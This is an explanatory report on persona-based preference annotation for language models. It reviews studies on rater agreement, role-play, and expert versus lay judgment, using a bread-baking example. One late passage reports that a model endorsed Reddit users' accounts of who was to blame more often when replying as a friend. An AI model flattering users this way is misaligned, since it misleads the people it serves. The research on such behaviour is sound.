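Take the version of the pair in which B says "warm water", so that both answers are accurate and only length and depth divide them. Two personas could read:

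| | Expert | Casual user |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Has baked every week for ten years and keeps getting dense loaves from a new flour | Has baked bread twice and wants to try again this evening |
| Wants | To understand the possible causes well enough to find the fault alone | A few things to do differently, in everyday words |
| Cares less about | How long the answer takes to read | Why the steps work |
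| Preferred response | A (long and technical) | B (three short tips) |

The same rater should pick A in the first role and B in the second.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind in *From Feelings to Metrics*, using language models as judges. They compared two models' answers to 100 programming problems. One model tended to be concise, while the other wrote like a tutor. The concise model won 3% of the time when the judges took the standpoint of a beginner and 91% when they took that of an advanced developer.

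In that study, the advanced persona wanted short answers and the beginner wanted detailed explanations, the opposite of the bread personas. So a rater can't infer much about which answer to prefer from the label "expert" alone. A rater told only to judge as an expert baker might picture someone who learned about gluten years ago and finds A tedious. Itzhak and colleagues also built a second advanced profile from the public material of a YouTube programming channel whose owner knows a lot but likes simple, tutorial-style explanations. With that profile, the concise model won only 28% of the time on a sample of 25 problems.

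In the original pair, B recommends hot water. The casual user doesn't know that hot water can kill yeast and would probably prefer B on reading it, even though A would be more useful. A rater who does know this has to decide whether to ignore that knowledge while playing the role.

Researchers have worded this instruction in different ways. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) asked raters which answer the person would prefer. Itzhak and colleagues asked human raters which response better served the persona. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asked raters whether they would feel understood and supported if they were the persona. A developer who wants accurate advice should ask which response better serves the persona, and should tell raters to use their own knowledge of the facts.

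### Why agreement might rise or fall

Assigning a persona might raise agreement because many disputes about which response is better are about who it is better for. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from existing preference datasets and had language models describe a person who would prefer each one. One prompt was about taking brownies to a cake sale. A person who values simplicity might prefer the direct answer that most people chose, while a practical person might prefer the rejected one because it also covers packaging.

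Three doctoral students rated 80 of these descriptions. They found the people who would prefer the rejected responses about as plausible as the others, but thought fewer users would fit those descriptions. If raters without a persona each imagine a different one of these people, assigning them all the same persona should make them agree more often.

A persona might also lower agreement, because raters have to imagine the person and may do so differently. A simple model shows when each effect wins. Suppose a share m of raters picture someone who wants the long answer and the rest picture someone who wants the short one. Each rater then picks the response that suits the imagined person 90% of the time. The chance that a rater picks the long answer is

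p = 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

and two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Situation | Share picturing the same kind of person | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, raters evenly divided about who is asking | 50% | 50% |
| Vague persona, such as "an expert" | 70% | 55% |
| No persona, but the prompt makes the user fairly obvious | 90% | 70% |
| Clear persona | 100% | 82% |

A vague persona helps a little when raters have no shared idea of the user, but it does harm when they already have one. Given the prompt "I've never baked before, why is my bread dense?", most raters would picture a beginner without help, and a vague persona could only distract them.

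Raters can also agree on who the person is but disagree about which traits should matter. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compiled attributes of real chatbot users from their conversations, such as "user is a Java developer". Three raters then decided whether each attribute should affect the answer to a new prompt. Their average kappa was 0.426, even though the researchers had chosen them after a pilot partly because they agreed reasonably well.

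The same raters later compared a generic answer with one tailored to the relevant attributes, and weighted kappa was 0.310. This did not test rater personas, because the raters gave their own preferences instead of playing the user. But anyone playing a role also has to decide whether, say, being a Java developer is relevant to a question about bread. Zhang, Liu and August conclude that, ideally, the user should be the judge.

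### What happened when raters played a role

In the human part of *PERSONA*, 80 participants recruited through Prolific played 20 invented people. Four participants played each persona, and nobody played more than one. Each persona came with 10 questions. The instructions told participants to adopt the person's mindset, choose the answer that person would prefer and justify the choice. The researchers took the majority answer of three participants and kept the fourth as a spare.

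The paper shows kappa between human raters only in a chart, without giving a value. It reports that kappa between GPT-4 and the human raters was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This suggests that people and the model often drew the same conclusions from a description, but it doesn't measure how well the people agreed with each other.

The choices may also have been fairly easy. A model had revised standard answers to fit each persona, so raters probably had to find the tailored answer in each pair. No group judged the same questions without a persona, so the study can't show whether the personas raised or lowered agreement.

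Castricato and colleagues built their personas mostly from demographic data and personality traits. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is liberal, likes gardening and often gestures while speaking. Those details could help a rater predict her view of a political question, and the researchers chose questions intended to divide people. But the details are little help with the bread question, because they don't show whether she likes long explanations.

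Itzhak and colleagues used personas much closer to an expert and a casual user. Six graduate students compared answers to programming tasks, judging either as a novice who values clarity and detailed explanations or as an advanced developer who wants concise, technical answers. Each student played both roles and made 12 comparisons in about an hour. For every pair, they chose a winner or a tie on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, and then overall. The researchers told the students not to judge correctness.

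The study used original prompts, taken directly from programming tests, and personalised prompts, which restated such tasks in a particular user's voice. One original prompt is a single-sentence request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version adds requests for an explanation before each block of code, a recap, a link to everyday statistics and some small experiments to try.

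| Prompt | Agreement between people | Kappa | Agreement between model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4% | 0.80 | 90.9% |
| Personalised | 40.0% | −0.17 | 100% |

The first row is not evidence that personas produce high agreement. Three language models had judged every candidate pair in advance, and the researchers dropped pairs on which the models did not agree enough on the winner, along with pairs of very long responses. That left 667 of the 1,196 candidates. These pairs had fairly clear winners, so people might have agreed on many of them with any persona or none.

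Raters had personas in both conditions, so the second row does not show that personas destroy agreement either. Only the prompts differed, and the personalised ones tended to be longer and to draw longer answers. In interviews afterwards, raters called the task difficult and exhausting, and several had skimmed parts of the longest responses. Raters also found it hard to judge whether a response met a technical request that they did not share or fully understand, such as a request for a particular kind of analysis of the algorithm.

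The sample is also very small. The 40% is an average over 15 pairs of raters, with only 24 shared judgments between them, fewer than two per pair. All six raters judged the same two calibration items. If one of these had a personalised prompt, as the counts suggest, it alone accounts for 15 of the 24 shared judgments. A three-to-three split on that item would mean that 6 of 15 pairs agreed, which is 40%. Itzhak and colleagues call the result for personalised prompts inconclusive and leave the details out of their main text.

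On the original prompts, raters nearly always agreed on the overall winner but gave the same answer about individual qualities only 54.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 78.9% when ties were left out, so raters often differed about whether a quality separated the responses at all. They agreed on tone and style 97.8% of the time but on how much mental effort a response demanded only 42.9% of the time. Raters given a persona can apparently agree on which response fits it without agreeing on why, which matters if the developer plans to train on the scores for individual qualities.

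### Characters that raters could not play

*EMPA* used a small pilot to test whether its automatic scores for chatbots' emotional support tracked what people feel. Raters studied a card describing a person's main worry, traits and state of mind until they could respond consistently as that person. They then rated each chatbot turn in the first person, on whether it understood them, whether it felt emotionally accepting and whether it moved on to concrete help.

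The raters disagreed substantially, and the researchers gave three reasons for not treating their ratings as ground truth. Raters struggled with personas far from their own experience, such as an elite climber, someone with a rare disease or someone with profound self-loathing, and fell back on stereotypes. The same reply can comfort one person and patronise another, so reliable labels would need many raters who really match each persona, and the researchers thought finding them was rarely realistic. The raters' own values, language preferences and daily moods also affected their scores, which differed between raters and drifted over time.

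Raters' difficulty in judging as unfamiliar people is the most direct evidence against using personas. Moods and drift affect raters in any kind of annotation, and raters often disagree about emotional replies. The three raters in *AttuneBench* agreed little more than they would have by chance. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues report no agreement score and had no group without personas, so we can't tell from the pilot how much of the disagreement came from the role-play. They also needed ratings precise enough to detect small changes in a persona's priorities. A developer who only needs to know which of two answers about bread suits a beginner can tolerate more noise.

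### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have had the same raters judge the same pairs of responses with and without an expert or casual-user persona. Any claim that these personas make preference annotation more or less consistent is therefore based on indirect evidence.

The nearest comparison is a study of political offence, *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) analysed labels for 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from three American news channels. Raters marked whether a comment offended them and predicted whether it would offend people with other political loyalties. The researchers call this prediction task vicarious annotation.

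Republicans agreed with each other more on all three measures when they predicted how Democrats or Independents would answer than when they answered for themselves. Democrats also agreed more when they predicted Independents' answers, but the results were mixed when they predicted Republicans' answers. Independents showed much the same pattern as Democrats.

Taking another group's standpoint can raise agreement, though not reliably. Republicans had the most room to improve because they agreed least about their own reactions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139, compared with 0.176 for Democrats and 0.208 for Independents. They may also share a simpler picture of their opponents than of themselves, so some of the extra agreement may come from a shared stereotype. Preference raters without a persona, by contrast, usually judge which response is better for an unnamed user instead of reporting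 a personal reaction.

In emotion annotation, even a minimal role can change how much raters agree, and whether agreement rises or falls can depend on the measure. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) collected emotion ratings for about 10,000 sentences on three five-point scales. Raters judged what the writer felt in one task and what an average reader would feel in another, with five ratings per sentence in each.

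Individual ratings correlated better with the group's average when raters took the reader's standpoint (0.634) than when they took the writer's (0.605). But ratings from the reader's standpoint also differed more from that average, by 0.386 points compared with 0.335. They were more extreme, which allows larger errors. When a sentence was equally emotional from both standpoints, the errors were on average the same size.

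*Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts* (2017), an earlier study by the same researchers, favoured the writer's standpoint overall, but its results depended on the kind of text. The two *EmoBank* tasks also had different instructions and gold questions, so standpoint may not explain the whole difference. Neither result justifies a general rule about which role gives more consistent labels.

A trial of assigned personas in preference annotation would need three conditions. In the first, raters would choose the better response. In the second, the guidelines would also describe the intended user and list that user's priorities. In the third, raters would get the same information and play the user. If agreement rose equally in the second and third conditions, the information would explain the gain, and the developer could drop the role-play. The same raters could judge the same pairs in all three conditions,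 in random order and with long gaps between conditions, so that differences between raters or in the difficulty of the pairs could not explain the results.

### Writing and checking a persona

Until someone runs that trial, the studies give some guidance on when a persona is most likely to help. The role should be one that raters can imagine from experience. Most people have been a beginner at something and can play the casual baker. The expert is harder to play because a rater can adopt an expert's taste for detail but not an expert's knowledge. Raters in Itzhak and colleagues' study had trouble even though they were graduate students judging code. If a choice depends on whether a technical claim is true, the developer should ask a real baker to check it and give raters the answer.

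The description should also state the user's priorities, because raters given only biographical details have to infer them. Developers could borrow a format from Balepur and colleagues, who used one sentence to give an attribute of the user and the preference that goes with it. A description in this format might read, "The user is new to baking and prefers a few steps to try tonight over an explanation of causes."

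Itzhak and colleagues suggest basing a persona's priorities on surveys, interviews, support requests and forum posts, and leaving a preference unspecified if there is no evidence for it. Otherwise the designers may write their own guesses about beginners into the persona and collect ratings that repeat those guesses. A persona can also specify too much. If the user always prefers the shorter answer, the developer could count the words instead of asking raters.

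Each persona needs its own gold items, because a correct answer in one role can be wrong in another. Buechel and Hahn followed this practice in *EmoBank*, where different people set the acceptable answers for the writer's and the reader's standpoints. For the bread question, two items would cover both the role and the rule about errors:

| Pair | Expert | Casual user | What a wrong answer suggests |
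|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B with "warm water" | A | B | The rater is not applying the persona |
| A, or B with "hot water" | A | A | The rater has let the persona override the rule about harmful errors |

The warm-water item works as a test only if raters see it in both roles, or if the developer also knows the raters' own preferences. A rater who always likes long answers will pass as the expert without adopting the persona. The developer can ask raters which answer they prefer themselves on a few pairs, outside the role. If a rater's choices as the casual user nearly always match their own preferences, even on pairs where other raters' choices change, the persona is probably having little effect. A developer who wants raters' own opinions shouldn't assign personas.

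It is unclear whether one rater should play several roles. Castricato and colleagues gave each person one persona, which prevents confusion between roles, while Itzhak and colleagues had everyone play both roles, which shows whether a rater's choices change between them. Neither group compared the two arrangements. Shorter tasks would probably help in either case, since raters tired enough to skim have little attention left for someone else's point of view.

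The developer should report agreement separately for each persona. Suppose four raters judge the warm-water pair as the expert and four as the casual user, and all eight give the answer that fits their role. Agreement within each persona is 100%. If the developer pools the labels, only 12 of the 28 possible pairs of raters agree, or 43%, which is less than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

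Pooling the labels can harm training too, because the reward model would score the two answers equally. Each label therefore has to be stored with its persona, and the reward model has to receive the persona as part of its input. If the product can't identify which kind of user is asking, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each persona, because even strong agreement among raters doesn't determine those weights.

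## Whether role-playing raters match real experts and real users

Raters who share a persona can all agree on what a beginner wants from an answer about bread, even if no real beginner wants it. To check whether role-players are right about a group, a developer has to compare their choices with those of the group's real members.

### Agreement on a stereotype

Take the bread pair in which both answers are accurate, and suppose that 70% of real beginners would choose B, the three short tips.

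| Who judges | Share choosing B | Agreement with each other | Match with a randomly chosen beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real beginners | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Role-players who all picture a beginner who wants quick tips | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Role-players who all picture a beginner who loves explanations | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Role-players with no shared picture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Role-players who share a stereotype agree with each other just as much when it is wrong as when it is right. Even when they are right about the majority, their labels can misrepresent the group. If 30% of beginners prefer response A and the rest prefer B, role-players who all choose B leave out that 30%, and a reward model trained on their labels would overstate how strongly beginners prefer B. Developers should be suspicious when role-players agree with each other far more than real members of the group do.

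Even a reasonable-sounding stereotype can mislead raters, such as the casual user in the bread example who wants a short answer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which estimates people's tastes from their choices between responses, finds that only 9% of users prefer shorter responses when other features are equal. When two responses differ in length by one standard deviation, a user with average tastes chooses the longer one 60% of the time. A beginner with a one-line question may still want three quick tips, but a developer should ask some beginners before assuming so.

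Users' tastes also vary too much for one persona to cover them. About 46% of users dislike emoji, for example. For links, emoji, tables, hedging and bold text, the spread between users is larger than the average preference, which means many users want the opposite of what the average user wants.

### Estimating a group's average judgment

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat taking another group's perspective as statistical estimation, where the target is the average of the judgments all the group's members would give. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, the target for that comment is 0.6. In preference annotation, the target could be the share of beginners who would choose response B over response A.

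Nobody can observe the target directly. A member who gives a personal opinion is one draw from the group, while someone who predicts the group's opinion gives an estimate of the average. If a developer averages k such estimates, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

The bias is how far the estimates are off on average. V is the variance of individual estimates around their own average. γ is the correlation between different raters' deviations from that average, and it is positive when raters share norms or sources of information.

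Only the last term shrinks as k grows, because when one rater guesses too high and another too low, their deviations partly cancel. But if raters are 15 points too low on average, the mean of a thousand ratings will still be about 15 points too low. The correlated part of the variance, γV, doesn't shrink either.

Suppose 60% of beginners prefer B. Role-players who predict this share are 15 points too low on average, their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and γ is 0.25. Randomly chosen beginners who report their own preference have no bias, but each can only answer A or B, so a single answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The typical errors (root mean square) are:

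| Number of raters | Predictions by role-players | Direct answers from beginners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 49 points |
| 4 | 20 points | 24 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 15 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 5 points |

With these numbers, predictions are better for up to six raters, and direct answers are better from seven onwards.

Amin and colleagues divide the bias into two parts. Raters may think of unrepresentative members of the group, and they may misjudge how those members would react. For example, an older rater guessing how young people would judge the slang word "slay" may think only of the few young people they know, then assume those people would find the word violent when they would take it as praise. Two 10-point errors in the same direction add up to 20 points, so the squared error is 400, twice the total from squaring each error separately.

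### Human predictions, direct answers and language models

Amin and colleagues compared people's own toxicity judgments of 120 online comments with predictions of those judgments by other people and by language models. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had said whether they personally found each comment toxic. Separate participants and the language models predicted what percentage of one of these groups would call it toxic.

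Human predictors systematically underestimated how many people would find the comments toxic. The accuracy of their average prediction improved quickly with the first few raters and then levelled off, as expected from the formula when bias and correlated errors remain. People predicted other groups' answers less accurately than their own group's, especially when women predicted men's answers.

A single prediction from the GPT models in the main comparison had a smaller error than a single human prediction for all three groups. For women's judgments, a single model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct answers from women. One woman's yes or no is a very noisy measure of the percentage of women who would say yes, and a model that reports a percentage avoids that noise. The model's advantage disappears with enough direct answers.

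An estimator can also do well on this test with little knowledge of the group, because most people find the same comments toxic and a good guess about people in general will be close for women, men and non-binary people alike. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested how accurately people and models predicted the difference between two groups on each comment. For men and non-binary people, the differences predicted by people judging for their own group correlated at 0.31 with the real ones, compared with only 0.05 to 0.08 for several models. For women and men, these human predictions correlated at 0.27 and the best model's at 0.34, which was not a significant difference. All of these correlations are weak, and the real figures for non-binary people are based on few answers per comment.

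A rater playing a beginner may match real beginners on most pairs just by choosing the response that nearly everyone prefers. Pairs on which beginners and experts choose differently are therefore a much better test of whether the persona works.

Amin and colleagues found another error that could affect trained raters. When models reasoned at length before answering, some stopped predicting the group's reaction and applied a definition of toxicity instead. For a comment that included "MEN ARE TRASH", a model reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. Human raters who have spent weeks learning a developer's guidelines could plausibly make the same mistake, choosing the response that best fits the guidelines instead of the one a beginner would like.

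The study covers toxicity, where a group's average judgment is fairly easy to define. It doesn't show how well people or models would predict preferences between two long answers. Its participants also gave percentages, while role-playing raters usually just pick a response. A developer who wants to know how a group's preferences are split should ask role-playing raters what share of the group would choose each response.

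### Whether imagining another person's view helps

Assigning a persona to a rater relies on the assumption that people judge more accurately for someone else when they try to see things from that person's standpoint. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this assumption in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective Mistaking*. Participants predicted other people's emotions from faces and postures, judged whether smiles were genuine and whether speakers were lying, and predicted their spouses' preferences and attitudes. Only some were told to take the other person's perspective.

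Most people asked beforehand expected that telling participants to imagine another person's perspective would help. The experiments found no consistent gain in accuracy and, if anything, a small overall loss, though participants were sometimes more confident. The instruction made them rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, participants who could talk to the other person became more accurate, while those who only imagined that person's perspective did not.

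Persona annotation differs from these tasks because a persona description can give raters information they didn't have, such as that the user has baked twice and wants to try again tonight. Eyal, Steffel and Epley's results suggest that such information may help, but that telling raters to imagine themselves as that user will add little.

In the vicarious annotation study by Pandita and colleagues, Americans predicted whether YouTube comments would offend people with other political loyalties, which allows a direct comparison between agreement and accuracy. The measure of match in the table is similar to Krippendorff's alpha, but it measures agreement between the predictors and the group they were predicting.

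| Who predicted whom | Agreement among predictors | Match with the group's own answers | Match between the group and all other raters' personal opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.164 | 0.140 | 0.148 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.172 | 0.127 | 0.154 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.178 |
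| Republicans for Independents | 0.141 | 0.171 | 0.178 |

Democrats agreed with each other more about what would offend Republicans (0.172) than Republicans did about what offended them (0.139). Yet Democrats' predictions for Republicans were the least accurate in the table. Republicans agreed with each other least when predicting for Independents, but they predicted that group's responses more accurately than Democrats did.

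In four of the six cases, the predictions matched the group less well than other raters' personal opinions did. For instance, Democrats' guesses about Republicans were further from Republicans' answers than the combined personal reactions of Democrats and Independents were. The comparison is rough because it pools everyone outside the group, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, these results don't suggest that adopting another group's standpoint reliably brings raters' answers closer to that group's. Independents predicted other groups best, perhaps because their own reactions were already closer to everyone else's.

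All the match scores are low, partly because members of each group disagreed with one another. Alpha among Republicans was 0.139, so nobody could match individual Republicans closely. A standard correction divides the match score by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal agreement. The corrected scores range from 0.82 for Democrats predicting Republicans to about 1.0 for Republicans and Independents predicting each other. On this measure, predictors knew a good deal about which comments would offend, though much of what they knew may be what offends people in general.

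### Reading an individual's emotions

Predicting what one person feels is harder than predicting a group average. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts, 729 in total, and mark which of 27 emotions, if any, each post expressed. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

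The researchers scored the majority labels with F1, which combines the share of chosen emotions that the author had also chosen with the share of the author's emotions that the raters found. A perfect score is 1. Raters who resembled the author scored 0.32 and the others scored 0.28. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 scored 0.40 by majority vote. The models scored higher because they found more of the authors' emotions (50%, compared with 29% for raters who resembled the author), not because the emotions they chose were right more often.

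The models also agreed with each other more than people did, but they shared at least one bias. Authors labeled 6.3% of their own posts neutral, while the models' majority vote labeled only 0.1% neutral. Adding more models with the same bias wouldn't have corrected this.

Raters did best when a post named its emotion with words such as "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the text gave few clues. One author introduced a pet dove in two short sentences and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. No rater could be trained to infer all of that from the text. The researchers found 9.2% of the authors' own labels hard to justify from the posts, but kept them because an author may have felt something the text doesn't show.

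Sharing an author's age, gender and race helped people only slightly in identifying what the author felt. For preference annotation, this suggests that a developer recruiting raters to stand in for beginner bakers should care more about whether they have baked before than whether they match the users' demographics. The comparison is limited because a rater judging two answers about bread only has to predict which one a beginner would choose, not identify what somebody felt.

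### How experts and laypeople differ

It would matter little which raters played which roles if experts and laypeople judged in the same way. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed ratings that three experts, a large group of students and a group of crowdworkers had given to 304 online debate arguments. Each rater scored overall quality from 1 to 3.

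| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.443 |
| Students | 0.233 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.140 |
| Experts and crowdworkers together | 0.180 |
| Experts and students together | 0.126 |
| Students and crowdworkers together | 0.083 |

Experts agreed with each other most, but they had developed the criteria that everyone used, so expertise alone doesn't explain their lead. The gap was smaller in a second dataset of 538 arguments, where agreement was 0.254 among experts and 0.173 among crowdworkers.

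The students agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did, but mixing students with experts or with crowdworkers produced less agreement than either group in the mix had alone. Romberg and colleagues found that experts' and crowdworkers' average scores followed the same general trend, while the students' scores were almost unrelated to either, so the students apparently had a standard of their own. A developer who chose students to stand in for experts because they were educated and fairly consistent would have done worse than with crowdworkers.

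The researchers also calculated how far off a model would be if it learned one group's average scores perfectly and then had to predict another's. On the three-point scale, it would be off by 0.43 points on average between experts and crowdworkers, and by 0.69 between experts and students. Better training on the first group's labels can't remove this error, because the calculation already assumes the model has learned that group's averages perfectly.

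Model responses on specialist subjects show a similar difference. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between two models' answers to 25 questions in their own fields. Ten lay users per field judged the same pairs. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%.

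The researchers also compared both groups' judgments of the pairs with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but with dietitians only 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%. These figures don't determine how often lay users and experts agreed with each other. In dietetics, for example, 80% and 64% are compatible with any rate of agreement between 44% and 84%.

Szymanski and colleagues then told GPT-4 to act as an expert. Its agreement with real experts rose by four percentage points in each field, and its agreement with lay users fell by four. Both changes were in the right direction, but four points is one question out of 25, and GPT-4 still didn't fully match the experts. When GPT-4 judged which answer was clearer, the persona reduced its agreement with psychologists from 70% to 40%, although this result is probably based on only about ten questions.

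The psychologists' written reasons suggest why. They often preferred short, plain answers because too much detail could overwhelm or worry a client, and one praised an answer as "short, sweet, and to the point". GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, and the researchers suspect that the expert persona made it favour technical language. A person playing a psychologist could easily make the same mistake. The experts also caught problems that raters can't learn to spot just by adopting a persona, such as a misleading claim about carbohydrates and a premature diagnosis from vague symptoms.

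A more recent paper, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), examined when GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit went beyond comfort and endorsed the user's account of who or what was to blame. When two clinically trained raters both found such endorsement, a majority of lay raters noticed it only 60% of the time, but lay raters correctly recognised its absence 86% of the time.

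The researchers had also told the model to reply either as a close friend or as a therapist. It endorsed users' interpretations more than it did by default when replying as a friend, and less when replying as a therapist. Lay raters still found the two roles similarly helpful and desirable. Their ratings were accurate as a record of what they liked, but a developer who trained only on those preferences would have had little reason to choose the therapist's behaviour.

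*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) provides similar evidence. Participants rated how confident they would feel following a chatbot's advice and how difficult following it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between responses that experts had called perfect and other responses. Only 22 responses were perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Even users who notice errors may not mind them much. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, a response with a perfect accuracy score beat an otherwise similar one that scored 7 only 57% of the time.

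Experts and laypeople sometimes agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated answers by language models above answers by human therapists. They were judging qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect, which people can recognise without clinical training. Experts and laypeople differ more when a judgment depends on spotting an error or a risk.

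### What a persona can and can't supply

A persona can give a rater priorities, such as the casual user's wish for a few things to try tonight, but not knowledge. Playing an expert may even do harm if it makes the rater more confident in technical language they can't check. Experts also can't easily set their knowledge aside. A baker playing a beginner may find A's explanation of gluten clear because the baker already understands gluten.

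Role-play also can't give raters the authority of the people a decision affects. Amin and colleagues accept that this limit holds even where a model would be the better estimator.

### Recruitment, divided questions or role-play

Recruiting real members of a group is the most reliable choice when the developer needs their judgment. It avoids the bias that comes from guessing how the group would judge, provided the recruits are reasonably representative. Ten beginners recruited from a baking forum, for example, may be much keener than most.

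Casual users are usually easy to recruit, so there is little reason to have other people play them. Experts are harder to recruit. Szymanski and colleagues found theirs through universities, hospitals and local practices and paid each $75 for 25 evaluations, while they recruited lay users online at about $12 an hour. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some worried about their knowledge going into training data. The team eventually divided the evaluation among experts, developers and a language model.

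The developer can make better use of scarce experts by splitting up the judgment, as Coyne recommends, and asking each group only the questions it can answer. Beginners could read a baker's notes on the errors in both bread answers, then say which answer they would rather follow. Chi and colleagues' results support this, because lay raters could report what felt helpful but often missed the endorsement that clinicians found. If beginners love a reply that a clinician considers risky, averaging the two judgments would hide the conflict.

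Role-play makes most sense when real members of a group are hard to reach for every pair but available for a check. Itzhak and colleagues, for example, asked people to judge as novice programmers, a group that a developer could sample. The individuals in *PERSONA* are invented, so there are no real choices to compare with the role-played ones, and *EMPA*'s researchers doubted that they could find people who matched their characters.

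For the bread personas, a developer could take 50 pairs in which one answer is short and the other long, both accurate, and ask ten different beginners to choose between the answers in each pair. With 500 choices, the average share favoring the short answer would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points. If beginners choose the short answer 60% of the time and role-players choose it 85% of the time, the role-players are exaggerating a real preference. Ten choices are too few to estimate beginners' preference on any single pair, because the standard error can reach 16 points.

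The check should also include the raters' own preferences, given without the persona. If these match the beginners' choices more closely than the role-played preferences do, the developer would do better to drop the persona.

More raters won't correct an error that the role-players share, so the developer has to change what the role-players know. The best source for this is the reasons the beginners wrote. They might say that they like short answers but want to know why the dough should double in size. The developer can add that to the persona and test the revised version on new pairs with new beginners.

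## Whether higher agreement gives better preference data

Developers pay for gold sets, pilots and rater training because they expect more consistent labels to be better labels. The argument has three premises:

1. Calibration raises agreement among raters.
2. Higher agreement means less noise in the labels.
3. Less noise gives better reward models and more reliable evaluations.

The first premise is fairly safe to assume where the guidelines had a gap, although many before-and-after figures make the gain look larger than it is. The other two hold only under certain conditions. A label is noisy if it differs from the right label for the project. In prescriptive annotation, that is the label the written standard implies; in descriptive annotation, it is the label the rater would choose after reading carefully.

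### When agreement tracks noise

If raters make mistakes independently, agreement is a good guide to how noisy their labels are. Two raters who each err on a share e of pairs agree on (1 − e)² + e² of them. Agreement of 72% then implies that each rater errs on about 17% of pairs, and agreement of 80% implies about 11%, which is a third fewer errors.

Higher agreement doesn't imply better data when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the worse response sounds more confident than the better one on 20% of pairs. Before training, raters choose correctly half the time on those pairs and 85% of the time on the rest. They then train on a badly chosen set of examples, in which the more confident response is usually the better one, and learn to trust a confident tone.

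| | Correct on the confident-but-worse pairs | Correct on other pairs | Overall accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 85% | 78% | 70% |
| After training | 10% | 85% | 70% | 76% |

Agreement has risen by six points, but accuracy has fallen by eight. Without gold answers from outside the group, the developer would see only the rise in agreement.

### What raters miss

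Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that a confident tone misleads raters. To learn what an overall quality score captures, they first had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request lowered it much less.

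In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers checked a subset. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Style of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
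| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors about three times as often in cautious text as in assertive text. The researchers checked about 60 responses in each style themselves and found no sign that cautious text was less accurate. Their error rate was 12.5% for cautious text and 24.6% for assertive text, perhaps because the cautious text was shorter and made fewer claims. With so few responses, that difference could be chance, and the researchers aren't neutral judges. But the crowdworkers' error rate for assertive text was only 2.2%, which is too far below the researchers' 24.6% to be explained by chance.

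Hosking and colleagues describe rater agreement in the first experiment as good. For factual errors, it was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which can be high when one answer dominates. Two raters who each marked 16% of texts at random as having factual errors would score about 0.63. The raters may therefore have agreed mainly that most texts had no factual errors, and hardly at all about which ones did.

A checklist helps with part of this problem: it can make raters give more weight to the errors they notice without helping them notice more. People who checked for errors before giving an overall score chose scores that followed the errors more closely. But the crowdworkers who missed so many factual errors were using the checklist too, and had been told to look facts up.

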